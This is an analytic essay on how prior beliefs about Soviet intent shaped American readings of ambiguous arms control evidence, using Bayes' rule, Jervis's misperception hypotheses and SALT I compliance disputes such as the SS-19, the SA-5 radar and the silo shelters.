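# How beliefs about a rival's intent shaped readings of ambiguous arms control evidence, from SALT to AI

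## How compliance evidence is judged and where beliefs about a rival enter

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Each party watches the others for breaches, but much of what it sees has more than one explanation. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials and scientists argued over whether the Soviet Union was cheating on its treaties with the United States, often while looking at the same data. It matters for any later agreement between rivals, including one on artificial intelligence, how much their beliefs about Soviet aims explain that disagreement.

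A dispute from 2003 shows how this happens. In his *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (2003), US secretary of state Colin Powell showed two satellite pictures of Taji, an Iraqi ammunition depot. In one, he pointed to a guard post and a decontamination truck beside a bunker and called them sure signs that the bunker held chemical munitions. In the other, taken on 22 December 2002, the truck was gone and UN inspectors' vehicles were arriving. Powell called the bunkers "sanitized" and suspected that someone had tipped Iraq off. Hans Blix, the head of the inspectors, responded nine days later in the *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. He said that the pictures were taken several weeks apart, that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He objected that the pictures could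 not distinguish routine activity from concealment. He did not say that Iraq was complying, and in the same briefing he complained that many proscribed weapons remained unaccounted for.

### Monitoring, verification and two kinds of ambiguity

Monitoring is collecting evidence of what a state does, and verification is judging from that evidence whether the state keeps an agreement. A satellite monitored Taji, and Powell and Blix disagreed only about verification, that is, about what the satellite evidence showed about Iraq's compliance.

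During the Cold War the two superpowers relied mainly on national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors that watch another state without entering its territory. The raw data mean little to a layperson. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reading satellite photographs alone took the sustained work of hundreds and possibly thousands of specialists. Powell admitted to the Council that he found such pictures hard to read. Political leaders therefore get evidence that has already been interpreted, and the public may get only the interpretation. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe, once told reporters about overhead photographs of acres of Warsaw Pact river-crossing equipment, which he took as proof of plans to head west. SIPRI asked how a picture of bridging equipment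 could show which way its owner means to cross.

Factual ambiguity is uncertainty about what the other side did, for example whether an underground nuclear test exceeded a permitted size. Legal ambiguity is uncertainty about whether the agreement forbids that action. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives the example of a ban on "rapid" reloading of interceptors for anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Americans disagreed over whether "rapid" covered a new Soviet system. Some disputes mix the two kinds of ambiguity, and a few involve neither, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Reagan administration and its critics at the Arms Control Association both judged a violation. Better sensors help only with factual ambiguity.

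With either sort of ambiguity, the same evidence can be read suspiciously, as deliberate cheating, or benignly, as permitted activity, error or noise. The suspicious reading has one lasting advantage because, as SIPRI notes, evidence can prove a violation, but no amount of it can prove that there has been none.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It needs two inputs. The prior is the probability of cheating that an observer holds before seeing the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the other side cheated, divided by how probable it is if the other side complied. The result is the posterior, the probability of cheating after the evidence. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of cheating divided by the probability of compliance, so that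 10% becomes 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a satellite picture is four times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is complying. A trusting observer who starts with a 10% probability of cheating has prior odds of 1/9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. A suspicious observer who starts at 60% has prior odds of 3/2, which become 6/1, or 86%. The first observer still thinks the rival is probably complying and the second is fairly sure it is cheating, though they agree on how strongly the picture points to cheating and neither has made a mistake.

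Further evidence of the same strength brings them together, though not at once:

| Pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 4 | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| One | 31% | 86% | 55 |
| Two | 64% | 96% | 32 |
| Three | 88% | 99% | 11 |

The first picture widens the gap, so sharing evidence may not bring quick agreement even between two perfectly rational people.

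This convergence has two conditions. One is that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if we assume cheating (or compliance), seeing one piece does not change the chance of seeing the next. A second photograph of the same truck on the same afternoon adds almost no evidence. Jack Zlotnick, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who took part in trials of the rule there, described a subtler case in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972). A large power threatens a small neighbor, and its troops then move toward the border. By then, an analyst who doubts an invasion has concluded from the earlier threats and military alerts that the large power will press its neighbor very hard but stop short of war. Troop movements fit that expectation almost as well as they fit an invasion, so their likelihood ratio is about 1, even if they look damning afterwards.

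The other condition is that both observers agree on how strongly the evidence points to cheating. Suppose the trusting observer thinks the pictures are equally likely whether or not the rival is cheating, as Blix did at Taji. More monitoring then widens the disagreement, because her estimate of the chance of cheating stays at 10% however many pictures arrive, while her colleague's rises to 99%.

Agreeing on the ratio is hard because it takes two numbers and people tend to supply only one. O'Neill reports that in 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that US intelligence called a system "high confidence" if it would detect a violation with a probability of 90% or more. That figure is only the numerator; the denominator is the probability of an alarm when the conduct is innocent. As O'Neill points out, a government could achieve a perfect detection rate by declaring a violation every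 time. If a system that detects 90% of violations also raises an alarm for 30% of innocent conduct, the ratio is 3, but if it does so for only 3%, the ratio is 30.

SIPRI describes a scheme for counting mobile missiles in which the same data can "confirm" both compliance and cheating. The owner moves its launchers among a larger number of shelters and opens some at random for the other side's satellites. For example, a treaty might allow 100 launchers among 1,000 shelters, with 50 shelters opened for inspection. An honest owner would show 5 launchers on average, and one with 150 launchers would show 7.5. A count of 6 would be unremarkable in either case, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. An observer who checks it only against the hypothesis he already holds will find that it fits.

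### The prior, the likelihood ratio and the threshold

Beliefs about a rival's intent can affect a verdict through the prior, the likelihood ratio the observer assigns to the evidence, and the threshold for acting.

**The prior** is the most defensible place for beliefs about a rival to enter. O'Neill argues that relying on it is not irrational prejudice, since it may rest on real experience of the other side's goals and political culture. Powell was open about his prior, telling the Council that it was "not dealing with an innocent party" and citing 16 earlier resolutions over 12 years. A court might exclude that record, but a government estimating probabilities would be foolish to do so. Still, a prior needs its own justification and has to give way as evidence accumulates. It should also take account of monitoring, because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. O'Neill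 built a game-theoretic model of this interaction.

Errors start with the **likelihood ratio**, which should reflect some beliefs about the rival but not others. Judging how probable a truck beside a bunker is if Iraq is hiding chemical weapons requires knowing something about how Iraq hides things. But the observer's opinion about whether Iraq *is* hiding them should not affect the ratio, because the prior already contains it. Suppose the observer who starts at 60% sees a report that is equally probable either way, so its true ratio is 1. Because he thinks cheating is likely, the report strikes him as suspicious, and he gives it a ratio of 1.5, which is just his prior odds counted again. Five such reports take him from 60% to 92%, though they contain no information about whether Iraq is cheating. His reasoning is circular because he uses a hostile image of the rival to decide what counts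 as evidence, then cites that evidence in support of the image.

The CIA's trials tried to prevent this. Analysts estimated only the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence, supposing each hypothesis true in turn. A computer stored the running odds, so nobody had to defend an earlier conclusion. Zlotnick found that analysts' prior opinions still influenced which reports they believed. In 1962, Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. He wrote that an analyst might doubt them because he doubted that Moscow would do anything so foolish. That analyst would count the same doubt twice, once in his low prior and again when he discounted the refugees' reports. A belief that a rival is benign can reinforce itself in this way as easily as a belief that it is hostile.

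Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of seeing something and of not seeing it add up to one. If missile deployments would show up 80% of the time under a Soviet crash program and 20% of the time otherwise, seeing them is four times as likely under a crash program as without one, and not seeing them is a quarter as likely. If the rival hides things well, that second ratio moves closer to 1, so the absence of evidence is only weak reassurance. But absence can't be evidence of guilt if a sighting would have been evidence of guilt too. SIPRI describes how Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy broke this rule in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, when they took the lack of evidence of large Soviet deployments as evidence that such deployments were imminent. The truck at Taji counted against Iraq both when it was there and when it was gone, which is coherent only if some other sequence, such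 as no truck in either picture, would have counted in Iraq's favor.

SIPRI's extreme case is John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953, who held that a communist government was essentially evil. A study of his public statements found no correlation between Soviet actions and his opinion of the Soviet Union. Such an observer assigns each piece of evidence whatever likelihood ratio preserves his belief. Stalin made the opposite error in 1941, when he was so sure of his pact with Hitler that he ignored obvious preparations for an invasion.

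**The threshold for acting** is the probability of cheating at which accusing, or another response, becomes better than holding back. O'Neill assigns a value to each of four outcomes: V1 for accusing a state that cheated, V2 for accusing one that complied, V3 for not accusing a cheat, and V4 for not accusing a state that complied. If p is the posterior, accusing is better when

p × V1 + (1 − p) × V2 > p × V3 + (1 − p) × V4

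Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (V1 − V3) > (1 − p) × (V4 − V2). Call V1 − V3 the cost of a miss, M, and V4 − V2 the cost of a false accusation, F. If both are positive, the observer should accuse when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a violation and making a false accusation are equally bad, the threshold for accusing is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and the trusting observer at 31% and the suspicious one at 86% should both accuse. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, it rises to 90% and neither should accuse. Their different beliefs about the rival lead them to act differently only when the threshold lies between their two estimates. The threshold is also lower for a private query, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, than for a public charge that might end the treaty.

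Under the rule, with a threshold of 50%, the trusting observer would accuse only if the likelihood ratio were above 9. The suspicious observer would accuse at any ratio above two-thirds, and so even on evidence that leaned slightly toward innocence.

Beliefs about intent affect the threshold through F and M. Someone who expects an unpunished violation to invite a larger one sets M high. Preferences also affect these values. Someone who never thought the treaty worth having loses little if a false charge wrecks it, so their F is low whatever they believe about the rival. Readiness to accuse is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that someone sees the rival as hostile.

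### Jervis on ambiguity and existing images

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew on psychology experiments and diplomatic history for the 14 hypotheses in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). His basic hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already have. It follows that the more ambiguous the data are and the more confident people are in an image, the more it affects their interpretation. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognize playing cards with the suit colors reversed than normal ones, and at first sometimes mistook the reversed cards for normal cards.

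Much of this is consistent with Bayes' rule. Ambiguous evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it should barely change people's beliefs. Jervis similarly argues that it is logical for someone who believes the Russians are aggressive to suspect their moves, and that too little rigidity can be as bad as too much. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis notes that he was no more open-minded than Chamberlain, since both fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into their existing views.

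Other hypotheses do describe errors. Jervis thinks that people err more often by clinging to an established view than by abandoning it too readily. Evidence about compliance usually arrives bit by bit, and he also proposes that people keep their view more easily when contrary information arrives that way than when it arrives all at once. Under Bayes' rule it should make no difference, because multiplying the likelihood ratios one at a time or all together gives the same answer.

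The last of the 14 is that people overlook how well evidence for their own theory fits other theories. Before Germany invaded Norway, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving toward it. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic and took their early course as confirmation, although it fit an invasion equally well. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they considered the numerator, the probability of that course given a breakout, but overlooked the denominator, its probability given an invasion.

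Three more hypotheses predict the direction of the errors. Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. They also see others' behavior as more centralized and coordinated than it is, which would lead them to mistake a subordinate's lapse for the leadership's policy. And they attribute another state's unwelcome behavior to its own motives when it may be reacting to them. These hypotheses have less support. Jervis says only that there "seem to be" more cases of imagined threats than of missed ones, and he gives no count. He adds that a government might sensibly leave the first tendency uncorrected if it thinks that wrongly trusting a rival would do more harm than a needless arms race. That argument concerns the threshold, and it justifies acting as though the rival were hostile but not believing that it is.

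Two of his recommendations to officials also serve as tests for historians. He advised people to say beforehand what evidence would count against their view, and to be wary when beliefs with no logical connection all favor the same policy. Americans who wanted a nuclear test ban tended to think that fallout was very harmful, that further testing would improve technology only slightly, and that a ban would make peace more secure. Opponents tended to disagree on all three. How harmful fallout is has no bearing on how useful more tests would be, so this pattern suggests that at least some people on each side chose their policy before they formed these beliefs.

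### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis discussed the choice between firmness and conciliation in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, explain the two positions and point out that Jervis himself wrote only of "deterrence". The notes added the label "deterrence model" to match "spiral model".

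In the spiral model, rivals arm mainly from fear, and harsh responses create the hostility they were meant to counter. A state punishes its rival, expecting better behavior, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state then concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, the rival seeks gain and tests resolve. It learns from concessions that threats work, so it demands more, and it may then dismiss a genuine warning and go too far.

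The spiral and deterrence models lead to different readings of a doubtful act under a treaty, such as an unexplained building or an oversized test. Someone who holds the spiral model expects a hedge against a feared attack, a blunder, or a sincere difference over the text, and thinks that an accusation would probably make things worse while waiting would do little harm. Someone who holds the deterrence model expects a probe, and thinks silence is dangerous because the next act will be bolder. A hostile image of the rival therefore raises the prior and lowers the threshold, both of which make an accusation more likely, and a benign image does the reverse. As a result, two officials can agree almost entirely about what a photograph shows and still disagree sharply about what to do.

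The accused state can unintentionally add to suspicion. In *Deterrence and Perception* (Winter 1982/83), Jervis observes that statesmen generally think their own intentions are clear, especially when those intentions are not expansionist, and so rarely consider how their actions look to an adversary. A government that knows its building is harmless may see no reason to explain it, and the other side may take the silence for concealment.

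Neither model holds everywhere. Notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list conditions that favor one or the other, beginning with whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, and riskier against a state that sincerely thinks its illegitimate claim is legitimate. The notes are about demands in general, but the point also applies to ambiguous treaties. When a treaty's wording is unclear, the rival may believe that it is within its rights, and it will then take an accusation of bad faith as a sign of the accuser's own bad faith.

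The two models make opposite predictions about whether firmness or leniency will worsen a rival's conduct, so a long enough record could in principle favor one of them. But the rival's next act tends to be as ambiguous as the last. Jervis argued in 1968 that the two camps disagreed because they perceived Soviet intentions differently, not because they differed in values, methods or general views of international relations. If he was right, people who disagreed about Soviet aims should also have disagreed, in a predictable direction, about particular radars, missiles and explosions.

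## Disputes under the first SALT agreements, 1972 to 1980

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, the first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side missile defenses at two sites, later cut to one, and up to 15 ABM launchers at test ranges. It banned mobile ABM systems and forbade either side to give air-defense equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles. The Interim Agreement, meant to last five years, froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the totals as about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. Either side could replace older launchers with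 new ones on submarines, up to a ceiling.

The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count silos but not missiles in a warehouse. Both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, including satellites, and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, though neither side had to change its existing construction practices.

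### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body that met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Its mandate covered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second part let a government ask about a puzzling act without calling it a violation. Sidney Graybeal became the first US commissioner after 14 years at the CIA and nine at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He stressed both parts of the mandate when he and his successor, Robert Buchheim, testified behind closed doors in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the transcript that November as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

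On the American side, a question began with intelligence and went to an interagency working group, and the president decided whether to raise it. The commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal thought this privacy let the two sides settle questions about an ambiguous act before outsiders decided that the agreements were failing. The commissioners took the privacy seriously. Minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record that they initialed rules for scrapping old launchers after two in the morning. Graybeal proposed telling the press how long they had met but not the hour, so that nobody would speculate about the reason.

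Compliance took up only a small part of the commission's time. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on dividing that time about equally between Soviet and American conduct, and found something American to complain about if Soviet conduct came up too often. The number of Soviet complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much the Soviets suspected.

The United States first raised compliance questions in the commission at a special session in early 1975. By 1979 it had raised eight and the Soviets six. The State Department described them all in its July 1979 report, *Compliance with SALT I Agreements*, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing. The Pentagon drafted an earlier account in January 1976, which is useful because the outcome of some disputes was not yet known. In *SALT Compliance*, a White House cover memorandum, Connor (1976) passed on President Ford's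 comment that the account "may answer responsible critics."

### New silos at the missile fields

In early 1973 Soviet crews began digging additional silos, of an unfamiliar design, at a number of ICBM launch sites. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the freeze. President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that June, and Moscow replied that they were hardened posts for the crews who would command the missiles' launch. Some officials in Washington had already guessed this but could not confirm it. The Heritage Foundation listed features that suggested missile silos. The structures were cylindrical, with doors that could blow away and suspension similar to that of launchers. If the Soviets had built them for their whole ICBM force, there would have been about 150.

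As more intelligence came in, American analysts moved toward the Soviet explanation that the silos were for launch control, and by January 1976 the Pentagon accepted it in its draft. But the dispute stayed open because the Americans worried that the Soviets might later convert the silos into launchers, which photographs could not rule out. Nobody had found a feature that would prevent conversion, and Moscow would not change the design. Washington closed the discussion in early 1977, once it was satisfied that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control.

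The Heritage Foundation distrusted most Soviet answers, but it thought it implausible that Moscow would install 150 illegal missiles, because satellites were sure to see them.

### The SS-19 and the undefined "heavy" missile

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". American negotiators had pressed for a definition by volume but did not get one. On the last day of the talks they issued a unilateral statement that the United States would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. The largest light missile at the time was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic meters. In April 1973 the Soviets began testing a replacement, the SS-19, with a volume of about 100 cubic meters.

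The two sides had agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15%, but this allowed volume to grow by more than that. A silo 15% wider holds 32% more (1.15² = 1.32), and one that is also 15% taller holds 52% more (1.15³ = 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that the increase could be in only one dimension, or in a combination of the two that came to no more than 15%. Even on his reading, the rule did not keep out the SS-19, and American intelligence found no silo that exceeded the limit. Graybeal said that the rule was meant to keep a much bigger missile, the SS-9, out of SS-11 silos, which it did, and that nobody "should have dreamed" that it solved the SS-19 problem.

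The United States raised the issue of the SS-19 missile in early 1975. The Soviets answered that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the negotiators had settled the matter in 1972. The commission soon handed the issue to the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, who made the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile.

The ambiguity was almost entirely legal rather than factual, and there was wide agreement even on the law. The Pentagon draft found no violation, though it accused the Soviets of "utter disregard" for the American statement and suggested that "circumvention" might be a fair word. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a Republican opponent of SALT II, called the replacement of SS-11s an obvious circumvention, and in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (Humphrey, 1980) he also held that the SS-19 should have counted as heavy. Another Republican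 opponent, Senator Malcolm Wallop, conceded in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (Wallop, 1983) that the replacement was "not a direct violation".

Graybeal judged the Soviet motive as harshly as the critics did. He believed that the Soviets had refused a definition because they knew how big the SS-19 would be. The critics concluded that Moscow would exploit any gap in a treaty and was therefore a bad partner, while Graybeal concluded that negotiators should leave no gaps. On the question of deception, his reading is stronger, because a government that openly rejects a definition before signing has not hidden its position. If anyone was misled, it was Congress. Graybeal recalled being told on Capitol Hill that if the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, it surely violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", and he admitted that some official explanations had suggested that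 the American statement would control the problem.

### The SA-5 radar

During Soviet missile tests in 1973, American sensors picked up a radar signal like that of the SA-5, an air-defense system that the Soviets had placed around about 110 urban areas. In April 1974 the signal coincided with the flight and reentry of ballistic missiles. By early 1975 American analysts were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles. Graybeal ranked this first among the eight American questions in importance to US security. If the Soviets could turn the SA-5 into an ABM system, they would have the basis for the nationwide defense that the treaty was meant to prevent.

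The treaty forbade testing an air-defense radar "in an ABM mode". The Soviets' use of the SA-5 radar could be read suspiciously, as an effort to upgrade the SA-5 or collect data for a new ABM system, or benignly, as a way to take measurements at a test range. The United States had declared in April 1972 that it would not object to radars used for range safety or instrumentation. When it raised the issue of the SA-5 in February 1975, the Soviets replied at the next session that they were using the radar for instrumentation. Graybeal told the senators that the American declaration "may have hurt us."

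The Pentagon draft argued that the instrumentation explanation was questionable because the Soviets had other radars for that job. It added that they also had ABM radars that could measure missile trajectories at least as precisely. The draft offered both points as grounds for suspicion, but the second counts against it. The first point makes the SA-5 signal less probable if the Soviets were complying, and the second makes it less probable if they were gathering ABM data, which leaves the likelihood ratio near 1.

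This argument does not rule out the suspicion that the Soviets were trying to upgrade the SA-5 itself, because an upgrade would have needed that same radar. But the State Department pointed out that an upgrade would also have required much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the system, and that none of these changes had occurred. The Heritage Foundation, criticizing the official account, found it strange that the Soviets would test the radar so often but never the missile. That is what one would expect if there was no upgrade program.

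The signal stopped in late February 1975, soon after the American complaint, and in April the United States said it considered the matter closed. The Pentagon took the stop as a sign that the activity had been at least a circumvention. The Heritage Foundation thought the stop had come too late, since the Soviets had by then run more than a dozen tests and learned what they wanted. This may be true, but a complying government may also drop a minor practice to end a dispute. Anyone who would have seen further tests as defiance has to count the stop as at least slight evidence in Moscow's favor.

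The State Department never determined what the radar was for and called the activity ambiguous. The Pentagon draft had called it the "one debatable exception" to its finding that there were no clear violations. The commission stopped the activity without establishing what it was.

### Covers over Soviet shipyards and American silos

In 1974 Soviet concealment of strategic weapons programs increased substantially. The United States cited activities at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at an ABM range, and covers over sections of submarine hulls. These practices had not prevented the United States from verifying the agreements, but it feared the trend. The Soviets answered that they had broken no rule, that there was no growing pattern of concealment, and that American shipyards covered submarines too. In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some of the practices had ended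 and that concealment was no longer expanding.

The Heritage Foundation reasonably asked whether this meant some concealment was continuing. It also saw that the exemption for existing construction practices almost encouraged evasion, and it wanted whichever side concealed something to bear the burden of proof.

The Soviets were demanding much the same of the United States. Since 1962 American crews had put shelters over Minuteman ICBM silos while working on them. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973 the crews used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States explained that the shelters kept the weather off while concrete cured and welders worked. The Soviets called them deliberate concealment. Graybeal considered this the Soviets' only real and legitimate complaint.

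In early 1977 the United States objected to a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, arguing that such a cover could reduce confidence whatever was under it. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied but took the net down. Around the same time, the United States decided to shrink its own shelters by almost half, though it denied that they had ever broken the agreement. The Soviets said that the smaller shelters still blocked their view. In November 1978 they complained more specifically that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. The United States stopped using shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned any that impeded verification.

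Each government judged its own covers by their purpose but the other's by their effect. The Americans knew why they had built shelters over their silos, but Soviet analysts could see only the shelters. Jervis's point that governments think their own intentions are obvious fits this case well, since the United States kept using shelters of various sizes for six years after the Soviet Union first complained through diplomatic channels in 1973. The dispute ended with a rule that applied regardless of a cover's purpose.

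### Launchers dismantled late

In one case the Soviets had undoubtedly broken a rule. When a new missile submarine began sea trials, the country that built it had four months to finish dismantling the land-based launchers it replaced. Under rules the commissioners initialed in 1974, crews had to remove the silo doors, the launch tube and other equipment, then leave the hole open for six months in view of satellites. By early 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers, but they had not finished 41 of them. They admitted this before the United States could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, apart from some minor discrepancies in procedure.

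The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson told the story differently in September 1979. He wrote that the Soviets had gone over their limit of 740 submarine launchers by August 1975, that American intelligence had counted six extra launchers when there were 23, and that the Soviets had lied about finishing by June. Raymond McCrory of the CIA answered most of these charges at the hearing. The Soviets could exceed 740 as long as they scrapped older launchers in exchange, and by August 1975 they had begun dismantling 34. The American estimate had indeed been six, but the Soviets reported 23, and later analysis showed that they were right. The published transcript, which has many deletions, contains no direct answer to the charge that the Soviets lied about finishing by June.

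The figure of 23 is strong evidence that the Soviets were not trying to hide extra launchers, because a government doing so would have no reason to report 17 more than the other side had found. The delay still broke the commission's procedures. Graybeal called it a clear violation, the only one he knew of, though he did not believe the Soviets had ever had too many working launchers. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures amounted to breaking the agreement they implemented. McCrory left that to the lawyers, and Graybeal said the procedures were legally binding.

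A smaller case divided people in the same way. The Soviets reported that they had dismantled some surplus ABM test launchers according to the rules, but the United States found that several had not been dismantled in full compliance. The State Department said the launchers had no strategic significance because the Soviets had deactivated them before the rules took effect. The Heritage Foundation replied that even minor deviations were interesting for what they revealed about Soviet behavior. But a lapse that gains nothing reveals little about intent, because a careless bureaucracy is about as likely to commit one as a government bent on cheating.

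Americans judged their own old launchers more leniently than Soviet ones. By 1966 the United States had deactivated 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, but it had not dismantled them to the standard it later asked of the Soviets. Most had passed to private owners or to state and local governments. Graybeal thought the Soviets complained about them only to even the score, but Buchheim told the senators that some were substantially intact. "We find absolutely nothing wrong with that because we are the good guys," he said.

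### Team B

While the commission handled these cases, a separate argument was going on about what the Soviets wanted. Critics complained that the CIA's forecasts in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let three outside panels examine its evidence and write competing estimates on air defense, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the strategic objectives panel. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and Nitze was a member.

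The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternate View* (1976), concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It criticized the CIA for counting weapons while paying too little attention to Soviet doctrine and history, and for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The criticism was partly justified, because evidence about capabilities alone cannot reveal a purpose. But the organizers had deliberately chosen people with a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA's, so the exercise showed how far people with that view could take the evidence, not whether an impartial reader would have reached the same conclusions.

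The best-known example of the panel's reasoning concerns submarines, which navies usually find by sound. The panel knew that the Soviets had spent heavily on other detection methods but had no evidence that they had deployed a system using one. It found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing.

Heavy spending is a fair reason to start with a higher probability that a system exists. Failing to see the system cannot raise that probability further, just as failing to see missiles did not make them more likely to exist during the "missile gap" scare. The panel also overlooked the simple explanation that the research had not produced anything good enough to deploy.

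The guess was partly right, since some Soviet attack submarines did carry sensors for detecting another submarine's wake. But no evidence has emerged that Moscow could find American missile submarines across the open ocean, which was the danger that mattered. The panel also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), put the actual number at 235.

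Soviet intentions are harder to check. After the Cold War, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers for the Pentagon. In *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), they concluded that American analysts tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how much fear of nuclear war restrained the leadership. Retired officers have reasons to present themselves as cautious, but their accounts fit a more defensive state better than the panel's picture of one confidently preparing to win a nuclear war.

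### Deception or questions answered

By the late 1970s, accounts of the SALT I record conflicted sharply. Melvin Laird, who had been Nixon's defense secretary when the agreements were signed, wrote in *Reader's Digest* in December 1977 that the Russians were cheating. At the 1979 hearing, Senator Charles Percy quoted Laird's charge that they had violated their treaties "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously". Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts. In a written answer, Buchheim summarized the official view that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern, and that none of it had affected the strategic balance.

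Calling these disputes "resolved" somewhat oversimplifies how they ended. The United States stopped treating the SS-19 as a compliance question and accepted it in SALT II, although the missile was neither withdrawn nor explained away. The Soviet explanation for the silos held up, while the SA-5 activity ended without an agreed explanation.

The critics' account has a deeper problem. In a dispute that never reached the commission, the Heritage Foundation seemed to treat evidence against Soviet interference as evidence for it. In October and November 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected intense infrared radiation from several places in the Soviet Union. Analysts at first suspected that the Soviets were using lasers to blind it, then concluded that it had seen large fires from broken natural-gas pipelines. The foundation was unconvinced. It reported that military analysts had found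 no natural source for the radiation, which they put at 10 to 1,000 times the intensity of a missile launch. This was a serious objection, if the measurements were right. But the foundation also said, as if this deepened the suspicion, that the sources were not at any known Soviet test facility. Fires can break out anywhere along a pipeline, while laser experiments are more likely at a test facility, so the locations were evidence for fires.

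Humphrey thought the record showed Soviet duplicity and American credulity, and he argued that officials had hidden the evidence. He cited a House committee's 1975 finding that officials had kept analysts and members of Congress from seeing information that suggested Soviet violations. He also cited Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, who wrote that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had key intelligence held back for more than two months in six cases, and in one case for almost six months. Humphrey's complaint has some merit, since the Pentagon draft itself admitted that restricting the intelligence may have encouraged rumors and been "somewhat self-defeating". But officials could have withheld the reports because they were sensitive or inconvenient, so the withholding does not show that the suspicions in them were correct.

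Wallop went furthest, complaining that senators on both sides were quibbling over whether particular acts were violations when the real question about a dictatorship's compliance was what the dictatorship intended. By then he was writing mostly about newer charges under SALT II, but he applied the same argument to SALT I. The Soviet buildup that worried him had taken place largely within the rules, so better compliance would not have reassured him. In October 1983 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, recommended Wallop's article to the president as "important conceptual background".

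The commissioners reached their milder verdict despite a hard view of the Soviets. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets treated secrecy as an asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. He said that they had tested American will, and that the "spirit" of an agreement meant little or nothing to them. But he did not believe they would sign an agreement that they had to break to reach their military goals. Cheating would delay programs, make weapons less reliable if crews could not test them properly, and always carry some risk of discovery. He therefore expected the Soviets to press every rule to its limit but seldom cross it, which is close to what the American complaints above show. The critics expected that a state that exploited loopholes would also break clear rules. They and Graybeal disagreed more about what kind of cheating a hostile state would find worthwhile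 than about whether the Soviet Union was hostile.

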